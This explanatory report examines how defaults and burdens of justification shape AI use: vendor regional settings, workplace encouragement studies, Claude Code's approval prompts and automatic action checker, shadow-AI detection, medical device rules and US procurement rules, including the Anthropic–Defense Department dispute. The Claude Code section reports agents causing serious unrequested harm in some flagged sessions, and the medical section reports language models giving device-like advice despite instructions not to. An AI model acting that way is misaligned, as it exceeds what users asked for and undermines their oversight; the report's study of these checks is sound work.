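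Vendors leave some features off by default. Microsoft, for example, does this with models whose provider retains customers' data, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (*Manage preview AI models*).

### Different defaults in different places

The same software can arrive switched on in Chicago and switched off in Paris.

| Feature | Default in most places | Exceptions | Reason given for the exceptions |
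|---|---|---|---|
| Google's "smart features", which Gemini in Workspace needs | On | Off in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK | None stated |
| Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot (January 2026) | On | Off in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries, such as Norway; unavailable in US government clouds | Data leaves the EU Data Boundary; no US government security certification yet |
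| Automatic installation of the Copilot app on Windows (resumed June 2026) | On | Doesn't happen in the European Economic Area | None stated |

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. Privacy law probably explains most of the other exceptions too, but the vendors rarely say so. *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, an older Google guide, says the settings "help support compliance requirements", which explains why they exist but not why their defaults vary. Microsoft explains that whether the Copilot app installs itself depends on the location of the customer's account, not the employee's, so a French company's employee in the United States doesn't get it automatically. Microsoft doesn't explain why Europe is exempt. It told administrators everywhere else "No compliance considerations identified" and advised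 them to review the change as appropriate (Microsoft, 2025).

Under Google's older arrangement for Europe and Japan, there was no default if the administrator set nothing. Google instead used a pop-up window in Gmail to ask users to choose.

Microsoft soon narrowed its European exception. A separate setting covers Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft turned it on by default for European and British customers whose accounts began after March 25, 2026. A notice to administrators in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* announced the same default from May 4 for customers who made no change. According to the notice, processing would take place outside the EU Data Boundary, but Microsoft would store no customer data there. On April 30, Microsoft told customers that Anthropic's models for editing Word documents would stay off by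 default in the same countries. An administrator in Paris who had changed nothing in January therefore could not assume that data would stay inside the boundary.

These documents show who has to act, but not how many administrators changed a setting or what they would have chosen if asked. Even a count of users wouldn't show the effect of the default, because Google changed Gemini's price, default and availability together, and any of the three could explain a later rise in use. Comparing Europe with the United States would mix the effect of the default with those of law, language and attitudes to privacy. A better comparison might use Microsoft's March cut-off, because a company that signed up on March 24 is probably much like one that signed up on March 26. If their defaults differed for a few weeks, Microsoft could check whether their use of Anthropic's models did too.

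### Growth inside companies that bought AI

Vendors have published more about how much customers use AI than about who turned it off. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that companies buy and administer centrally. The text it produced for customers, measured in tokens (pieces of words), rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output rose nearly fourfold among companies that had already adopted it by June 2025, so they accounted for about half the growth.

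Unlike the worker surveys, the logs don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they did. They also include weeks when a company had the product and nobody used it. But they start when a company adopts ChatGPT Enterprise, after it has already decided to buy. A company that gave up on the paperwork never appears, and one that chose another vendor's AI counts as a non-adopter.

Among American public companies, the adopters were larger and more valuable than the others, and spent more on research and administration. They may have more staff to write the memos, but they also have more work for a chatbot to do, so it is hard to tell why they adopted. The growth after adoption is equally hard to attribute, because the models were improving while employees were learning to use them. Measuring how much of the growth a default caused from the logs would require similar companies that had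 the same models under a different default.

In the logs, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior employees, which complicates the picture of senior staff as the keenest users. In some of the surveys, however, executives were especially likely to report using unapproved tools. Both patterns could be true, since the logs count messages in an approved product and the surveys count people who report using unapproved ones. Chatterji and other OpenAI employees wrote the study with two academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors.

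### Encouragement from the employer

A Danish study comes closer to having a comparison group, because it covers workplaces with different approaches to chatbots. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers, to take a survey. About 25,000 of them, at 7,000 workplaces, responded in late 2024. According to the workers, 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21 percent allowed it and 6 percent prohibited it.

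Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation and adjusted for age, gender and experience. Where the employer took no initiative, 41 percent had used a chatbot at work. The share was 57 percent where the employer only supplied an official chatbot, 69 percent where it only offered training, 76 percent where it only encouraged use and 93 percent where it did all three. Daily use rose from 7 percent with no initiative to 18 percent with encouragement alone and 28 percent with all three.

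Here, encouragement was associated with a larger increase in use than an official chatbot was, although surveys of unapproved use had suggested that availability mattered most. Most of these workers could already open a public chatbot. Encouragement may have protected them from blame as a manager's approval would, leaving them with less to justify.

Employers can go beyond encouraging AI use and put the burden of justification on people who don't use it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention Shopify, an e-commerce company that has publicly made AI use a baseline expectation. An employee there who prefers to work without AI may have to justify that choice.

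Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparison descriptive. Employers may encourage chatbots because their staff are already enthusiastic, and enthusiastic workers may be more likely to notice an encouraging email. Several checks make these explanations less likely to account for the whole pattern. It held after they adjusted for the employer's size, age and productivity and for the tasks each worker did, and when they used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own. Employers' observable characteristics accounted for only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so apparently similar employers often had different policies. Those employers could still have differed in ways that nobody recorded, such as having a manager who loves new technology.

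Assigning the tool at random could deal with that problem. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment by Dillon and colleagues in which companies offered Microsoft's Copilot to randomly chosen workers. A worker's company strongly influenced whether they took up the offer. This supports the idea that the workplace matters, though the experiment randomised access to Copilot, not encouragement to use it.

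The Danish figures also suggest that some employer-approved AI use happens in less constrained tools. Only 61 percent of the employers that encouraged chatbot use had an official chatbot, so many staff at the other 39 percent presumably used public ones. This isn't shadow AI, because the employer approved it, but it may be subject to just as few institutional controls over data.

### Approving what an agent does

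The question of what to permit an AI agent to do comes up many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a long time asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Users therefore started with the more constrained option and had to act to loosen it.

New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic attributes the change to growing trust but allows that some of it may come from users adjusting the manual default to suit themselves. People who dislike the product also stop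 using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

Experienced users gave the agent more autonomy but still paid attention. They interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

Claude Code's cautious default was weaker than the generic-drug default in Pennsylvania, possibly because keeping it took repeated effort. A doctor who accepted the generic had nothing more to do, while a programmer who accepted Claude Code's default had to answer another prompt a minute later and could end the interruptions by changing a setting once.

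Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the approval prompts they saw. It also reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. As with the drug alerts that doctors override, the approval rate alone can't show that users were careless, since most of the commands may have been harmless.

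Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a programming task without telling them what the study measured, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent after the tester had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

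The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Some of those rejections surely concerned taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people use their judgment when an agent asks them about something substantial.

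### The case for fewer prompts

An approval prompt offers no protection if nobody reads it. It can also do harm, because it leaves a record that a person approved the action, and the user may then take the blame for a danger they had no realistic chance of catching among a hundred routine requests. Constant prompts can even drive people to turn off every check. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the automatic check because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers toward doing so.

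On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. The check allows safe actions, and if it blocks a risky one, the agent looks for another route. Users who want to approve each action now have to select that option, unless they had already chosen their own setting. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan kept the old default at first, which Anthropic said would give their administrators time to review the change. In October, it promised to email those administrators before switching their organisations too.

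Whether this made Claude Code less constrained depends on how someone had been using it. The change replaced a person's permission check with an automatic check. Someone who had turned off all the prompts got a more constrained tool. For someone who read every command, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that the automatic check is "arguably a regression". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

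Evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from the experiment. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in automatic sessions, a smaller share of those flagged sessions would involve serious harm even if the danger were the same.

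The staggered change of default allowed a better comparison. For a while, new sessions on small-team plans started with the automatic check and those on Enterprise plans didn't. Anthropic could compare how both groups changed after August 14, including how many people went back to manual approval. The figures in its announcement all predate the switch, and Anthropic, which sells the product, has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without stopping.

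Employers can choose a default setting for all their employees at once. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made the automatic check the default for all 550 of its employees. In such a company, the administrator makes the choice that matters, and a log of individual approvals doesn't record what reasons the administrator had to give for it.

### Looking for agents nobody approved

Vendors' logs cover only their own products, and an employer can read them only for tools it knows about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, November 2026) tested whether software could find tools the employer doesn't know about. Its program, Agent Detector, scans Windows computers for signs of AI agents, such as connections to AI services, installed products and configuration files. It doesn't read prompts or documents.

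Agents are hard to tell from ordinary software, since many harmless programs also contact a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis built 12 artificial agents, three AI components that weren't full agents, and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same programs as the agents but contacted non-AI services. Two simple detectors that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none of them, and it found all 12 agents in most of its five runs.

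Those results come from a single laptop. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after it failed on some of the same cases, so its success on those cases shows that the corrections worked, but not how well it would do on new ones. Most of the artificial agents were easy to detect because they stayed connected throughout. One that connected only now and then, as many real agents do, appeared in about a third of scans.

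The paper therefore provides no estimate of how many unapproved agents companies have. Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make unapproved technology grow exponentially, because they can create more tools that also escape approval, but they present this as a model, not a measurement. They cite a vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 developers' environments, in which about half had at least one connector that gives AI access to other tools. Developers aren't typical employees, and some of those connectors may have had approval.

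Agent Detector treats a tool as unapproved unless the organisation has listed it as approved, so the burden falls on whoever wants the tool. When it finds an unapproved agent, it displays a notice that the employee must tick a box to close. It doesn't block the agent or ask for a reason, but the notice returns with each hourly scan that still detects the agent. Canale and Soulis measured whether the software finds agents, but not whether employees stop using them after the notice appears.

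## Medical software rules and clinicians' use of general chatbots

Employers decide which AI tools their staff have to justify, but in medicine the law also places a burden of justification on the companies that make the tools. A company that sells software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software works, while the maker of a general chatbot usually doesn't have to show the FDA anything, even if doctors ask the chatbot about sepsis. This makes the chatbot less constrained in one respect, prior testing. If the law makes specialised tools scarcer, slower to arrive and more expensive, clinicians may turn to untested ones instead.

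### How software becomes a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so makers have a reason to deny that intention. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' questions using their own health records, and stated that it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that this disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is a medical device. The FDA can also infer a maker's intention from the product's design and distribution, and from what the maker knows about how customers use it. On this argument, a health chatbot that does nothing to stop people seeking a diagnosis is a diagnostic product. The essay calls on the FDA to adopt that view, which the agency had not done when the essay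 appeared in May.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation, even if its maker openly sells it for medical decisions. The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. Drug interaction warnings, which doctors often override, can qualify.

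The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list, or calculated a patient's risk of a disease. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now go on sale without review, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours still needs review.

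In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger point out that such software still fails the FDA's test, and that the agency has chosen not to regulate it but could reverse that decision. They also ask whether the FDA, which made the changes without seeking public comment, has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

### The same question about sepsis

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department suspects that a patient's infection is turning into sepsis. The doctor could consult Sepsis ImmunoScore, a program that uses up to 22 items from the patient's record to assign one of four risk categories. Or the doctor could type the same temperature, blood pressure and test results into a general chatbot and ask how likely sepsis is in the next 24 hours.

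Prenosis, which makes Sepsis ImmunoScore, applied to the FDA in May 2023 and got permission to sell it 11 months later. The order from FDA (2024) also sets out what the maker of any similar tool must provide:

- accuracy results from a representative group of patients, using data kept separate from the data that trained the software, with separate results for relevant groups of patients and for each study site
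- tests of how the software copes with missing or slightly wrong inputs
- an assessment showing that clinicians can use it safely and interpret its results correctly
- labelling that describes the evidence and the situations in which the software may perform poorly
- a plan for checking its performance after it goes on sale.

The next applicant could follow this list but didn't get a quicker decision. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that Bayesian Health submitted its own sepsis tool in March 2025 and received clearance in April 2026, almost 14 months later.

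The chatbot's maker doesn't have to give the FDA any of this evidence if it doesn't intend the chatbot for medical use, but would have to provide all of it if it advertised the chatbot for predicting sepsis. The burden therefore depends more on what the maker claims than on the answer the doctor receives. A disclaimer that appears to limit users can also spare the maker the cost of testing.

A disclaimer also doesn't stop the model from answering. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested two popular language models in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* and found that they readily gave advice that would make software count as a medical device, even after instructions to stay within the FDA's guidance. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, this happened most often in simulated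 emergencies. The FDA is strictest with specialised software in emergencies, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to check the software's reasoning.

The contrast is smaller in practice. When the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive noted that hospitals were already using sepsis tools the agency had never reviewed. For less urgent questions, the 2026 guidance now allows a company to sell doctors, without FDA review, a program that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, provided it meets the other conditions.

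A company that builds such a program on a language model may still struggle to meet the independent review condition. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that generative AI can't meet it, because a model's explanation of its advice is not the process that produced the advice, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. If the FDA agreed, a chatbot built and sold for doctors would need clearance, while a general chatbot giving the same advice would not.

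### Europe and the note-taking tools

European Union law is stricter with makers of specialised software. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* explains that the EU classes software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to clinicians as a device of at least moderate risk. The maker must also identify and control the risks of a particular medical use, which is hard for a model with general abilities, according to *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. Makers of general chatbots mostly avoid these requirements as they do in America, by telling users not to rely on the chatbots for clinical decisions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses these chatbots for health decisions anyway, and that they probably wouldn't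 meet the device rules.

Ambient scribes record a consultation and write it up, which saves the doctor from typing notes. Hospitals badly want them, and Britain has had to decide which ones count as medical devices. The MHRA, Britain's device regulator, gives examples in its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026).

| What the scribe does | What its maker claims | Medical device? |
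|---|---|---|
| Summarises the consultation for the doctor to check | It reduces paperwork | No |
| Summarises the consultation for the doctor to check | It "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Also suggests diagnoses or treatments when the doctor asks for "insights" | It only summarises | Yes |

The first two products are identical. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that similar tools may face different rules because of their marketing, and the regulator's own example supports this. But the third product shows that a maker who promotes a feature with a medical purpose can't avoid regulation just by denying that purpose.

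The College also argues that a summary is never purely clerical, since the software selects which of the patient's remarks are important enough to keep. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade body techUK welcomed the clarity.

The guidance relaxed an earlier NHS requirement that many suppliers had ignored. In April 2025 the NHS encouraged doctors to use AI for taking notes. On June 9 it sent a letter warning them that unapproved products could harm patients, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software*. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that the NHS also ordered its bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't meet its standards. Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* quotes the letter's statement that non-compliant products were "still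 being widely used in clinical practice", some of them as free trials. At the time, any AI scribe that wrote summaries had to be registered as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, for which makers certify themselves.

Since July 2026 a scribe that only transcribes and summarises hasn't needed even that, but NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* still tells hospitals adopting one to appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and a hazard log, assess the risks to patients' data, connect the product to their records system, train staff and monitor the results. A pilot can last up to four months and can't be used to get around the rules. The guidance isn't for individuals who want to use unauthorised apps. A doctor who quietly uses one on a personal phone breaks the rules but writes none of these documents, much like the caseworker with the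 public chatbot.

### Clinicians who use unapproved AI

In December 2025 Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software, commissioned an online survey of 518 people at American hospitals and health systems, about half of them care providers and half administrators. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 17 percent admitted using unapproved AI tools at work. Of those, 45 percent gave a faster workflow as their main reason and 24 percent said the unapproved tool worked better than the approved ones. Curiosity or experimentation was a reason for 26 percent of the care providers who had used such tools and 10 percent of the administrators. Only 14 percent of providers with less than five years' experience had used an unapproved tool, so new clinicians were not the main users.

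Fewer than 90 people gave these reasons. The sponsor sells AI built for medicine, and its chief executive uses the results to argue that clinicians should use only that kind of AI.

Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that one in ten respondents had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. If that means one in ten of everyone surveyed, it is about 50 people, more than the 40 or so care providers who admitted to any unauthorised use. Administrators who also treat patients, or who understood "patient care" loosely, may explain the difference. The 57 percent in the headline is also uncertain, because it appears to add the 40 percent who had encountered unauthorised tools to the 17 percent who had used them, and many people could belong to both groups.

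### Whether the rules cause the use

Device law could be responsible for this use only if it kept helpful specialised tools from clinicians and they turned to general chatbots as a result. The long FDA reviews offer some support for the first condition. The answers of the 24 percent who said that unapproved tools worked better are consistent with the second, but approved tools can be poor for many reasons, including a hospital's budget.

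Other details of the survey count against the explanation. Administrators were about as likely as care providers to have used unapproved tools (19 percent compared with 15), although device law has little to do with most administrative work. The overall share is also lower than in most surveys of office workers, whose tools don't need medical clearance, though the comparison is rough because health workers use less AI of every kind. "Unapproved" here also means that the employer hadn't authorised the tool, whether or not the FDA had cleared it, so the category includes cleared software that a doctor uses without permission and excludes a general chatbot that a hospital has authorised.

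The British experience also suggests that device law was not the main obstacle. Suppliers only had to self-certify, yet many clinicians used products that fell short of the standards. A free trial that saves an hour of typing is attractive with or without a device rule. Hospital paperwork is heavier than self-certification was, and is still in place.

The rule changes of 2026 make a better test possible. The FDA relaxed its rules for many non-urgent tools but not for urgent ones. If device law had been driving clinicians to general chatbots, clinicians should gradually use these chatbots less for non-urgent questions as specialised products appear, while their use for urgent questions should change less. The December 2025 survey took place just before the change, but it would be a poor baseline because its published results don't separate the two kinds of question. For now, there is good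 evidence that the law puts a heavier burden on makers of specialised tools, but only weak evidence that this burden explains clinicians' use of general chatbots.

### Accuracy and responsibility

A tool can get FDA clearance without being highly accurate. Bayesian Health tested its sepsis software on 7,732 visits to four hospitals, and physicians reviewed the records of every visit that might have involved sepsis. According to the summary published by FDA (2026), the software raised a flag within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis in 185 of 233 cases, or 79.4 percent. This missed the study's target, which required the low end of the margin of error to be above 80 percent. The FDA still cleared the software based on its overall performance.

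Only 11.7 percent of the flags were correct, so staff would see seven or eight wrong ones for every right one. This is partly because 3 percent of the visits involved sepsis, and false alarms are hard to avoid when a condition is that rare. Some flags were counted as wrong because they came too early or too late, even though the patient did have sepsis.

A current general chatbot might well do better than this, or than older cleared software. Cleared products can fall behind because their makers may need to file a new submission before making substantial changes, while chatbot makers release new models every few months. The two models that Weissman and colleagues tested are at least two years old, and the study measured whether they gave device-like advice, not whether the advice was right.

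Warnings about chatbots often have little to do with measured accuracy. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, by British colorectal surgeons, calls public chatbots unsafe for direct clinical care partly because they aren't regulated devices, which concerns their legal status rather than their accuracy. It also says they invent information, which is a better reason. Fierce Healthcare notes that the safety organisation ECRI named misuse of AI chatbots a top health technology hazard for 2026, but ECRI's ranking doesn't count injured patients. The Petrie-Flom essay mentions chatbots giving misleading medical advice nearly half the time, but it is discussing consumers. A doctor will usually describe symptoms more accurately and notice more of the mistakes.

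Still, a hospital that buys Bayesian Health's tool knows that the tool missed about one case in five in testing, and can decide how closely to watch the patients it doesn't flag. Nobody has to give the hospital an equivalent figure for the chatbot, and any such figure may be out of date within months. Bayesian Health's software also monitors every adult patient continuously, including those nobody suspects of having sepsis, whereas a chatbot on a doctor's phone answers only when the doctor thinks to ask. Sepsis ImmunoScore competes more directly with the chatbot, because it is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

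Another defence of general chatbots is that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, a study of chatbots reading children's heart traces, says legal responsibility stays with the clinician and the institution, but finds the evidence doesn't support routine use outside validated, supervised arrangements. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) likewise makes users responsible for checking what an AI scribe writes. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates are dismayed that this approach relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. A doctor who wasn't listening for a detail may not notice that the summary left it out.

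Being responsible for a patient may also do less to make doctors careful when they use a tool privately. Bayesian Health's flag appears in the patient's record, where a lawyer could later find that the doctor ignored it. Mock jurors have harshly judged radiologists who wrongly contradicted an AI. A chatbot conversation on a personal phone may leave no such record, so the doctor is less likely to have to explain what the chatbot said, despite being equally responsible for the patient.

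Bayesian Health's study could settle part of the argument about accuracy, because physicians have already determined which of its patients had sepsis and when it began. Researchers could give a current chatbot those patients' records, hour by hour, and count the cases it caught and the false alarms it raised.

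## United States government purchasing rules for AI, 2025 to 2026

Medical device law may push clinicians towards untested chatbots by accident, but the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) moved the burden of justification on purpose. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's leaders to adopt AI faster and changed which of them had to justify their decisions. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause that would also limit vendors' say over how agencies use their AI. By then Hegseth had moved to expel Anthropic from defence work after it refused his terms.

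### The January memo

Under the memo from the Department of War (2026), the Chief Digital and AI Office can direct any part of the department to release data to people with security clearance and a valid purpose. The memo does not require officials to give reasons for approving the office's requests, but an official who denies one has seven days to justify the denial to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who will either resolve the matter or take it to the Deputy Secretary.

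Suppose the office wants soldiers' medical records for a tool that predicts injuries, and the officer in charge of them doubts that the tool will keep them private. The officer has a week to justify that doubt to the Under Secretary, whose job includes speeding up AI. If Tetlock is right about audiences whose views are known, some officials will release data they would rather withhold. Others may give a stock sentence about security, as doctors did with drug alerts, but that works only if the Under Secretary doesn't read it closely.

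The memo also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" that Hegseth wants to eliminate include obstacles in testing, certification and the approval that software needs before it can run on the department's systems. The burden hasn't fully reversed here, since a test stays compulsory until the board waives it. But Hegseth didn't tell the board to give reasons for a waiver, or to hear from the people who wrote the requirement. (Civilian agencies waive safeguards on high-impact AI under separate rules.)

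Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A vendor whose usage policy is stricter than the law has to drop the extra limits or lose the department's business.

Other parts of the memo discourage caution without forbidding it. The department is to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying them. A tester who needs six weeks will miss the target. The Deputy Secretary receives monthly figures on the speed of the department's seven leading AI projects. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review, so a commander who wants to train without it may have to defend that choice, much like an employee at Shopify.

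Hegseth's stated reason is that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend). The memo doesn't estimate either risk, though he may be right. It orders measurements of speed, usage and effect on missions, which could reveal the harm from delay, but it doesn't order a count of waivers or of any accidents that follow them.

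### The civilian contract clause

GSA's clause began as a draft on March 6, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). That draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have licensed the government to use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose. Under the draft, the AI "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. With those terms in place, the vendor in the county example could not have held a federal agency to its ban on using the AI to decide benefits claims.

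The draft would have required vendors to switch off filters that enforced their own policies, but not to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could presumably have remained. Few agencies could have told whether a filter or the model's training had stopped a request.

The same draft required a vendor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change to its service that materially weakened safety guardrails. The vendor also had to describe the change's purpose, how it had evaluated the change, and what new problems might follow. The ban on refusals and this reporting duty are consistent if the aim was for the government to decide which limits to keep. But the vendor didn't need permission to make the change, so an agency might already be using the weaker version when it found out.

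A vendor could have kept a limit only by getting the agency to agree to a licence change for each order. The draft also required vendors to disclose whether they had modified a system to meet non-federal regulatory frameworks, which would have added a little paperwork for a company that had built in extra limits to satisfy European law. The draft tightened controls in other respects, requiring a way for people to oversee and interrupt the AI, summaries of the steps an agent took, and strict separation of government data from other customers' data.

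The draft met "substantial pushback from industry" (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA published a second version on June 17, with a title that referred to safeguarding data instead of AI systems. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed its "narrower license grant". The June draft also gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could terminate a contract for cause. But it reached further down the supply chain, extending duties to model developers who might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

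GSA then issued a final text without waiting for formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, though contracting officers could use it earlier and add it to existing contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that vendors still have seven days to tell the government about changes that materially weaken guardrails. The final text drops most of the March draft's language about "unbiased AI" and instead requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately.

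Will doesn't mention the ban on refusals, so it is unclear whether the ban survived. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, the final clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms. How much of a vendor's usage policy this cancels depends on how broad the remaining licence is.

| Rule | Who carries the burden | For doing what |
|---|---|---|
| Defense memo: data | The official who holds the data | Refusing to release it |
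| Defense memo: tests and reviews | Whoever wants a waiver | Skipping a requirement not set by statute |
| Defense memo: contracts | The vendor | Keeping a limit on lawful military use |
| Defense memo: exercises | The commander | Leaving AI out |
| GSA, March draft | The vendor | Keeping its own limits on lawful use, and weakening guardrails |
| GSA, June draft | The vendor and its whole supply chain | Handling government data |
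| GSA, final text | The vendor | Weakening guardrails |

One change in the final text makes it easier for agencies to be cautious. The June draft let the government suspend a tool until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, which implies that an agency had to identify a problem first. The final text lets the government suspend use "at any time". A civilian official now needs less justification to act on unease about a chatbot than a military records officer needs to act on unease about a data request.

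### Two limits that Anthropic kept

The any-lawful-use policy was first seriously tested before most contracts included it. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Defense Department had granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

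Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for this work. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, which Anthropic's ordinary customers could not assume were permitted. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude.

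In the autumn of 2025, some months before Hegseth's memo, the department told Anthropic it had to accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its three million staff. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predates AI that can combine scattered information about millions of people. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

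Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits.

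Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that Hegseth relied on two laws for the designation and that the company had to challenge them in separate courts. Lin ruled on the challenge to the first law on August 27. That law puts a burden of justification on the Secretary, who must do two things before excluding a company: determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which measures the department considered and why it rejected them.

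Hegseth stated that no such measure was available, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record that discussed any. The department could, for example, have simply stopped buying Claude. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical, and all left out the required discussion.

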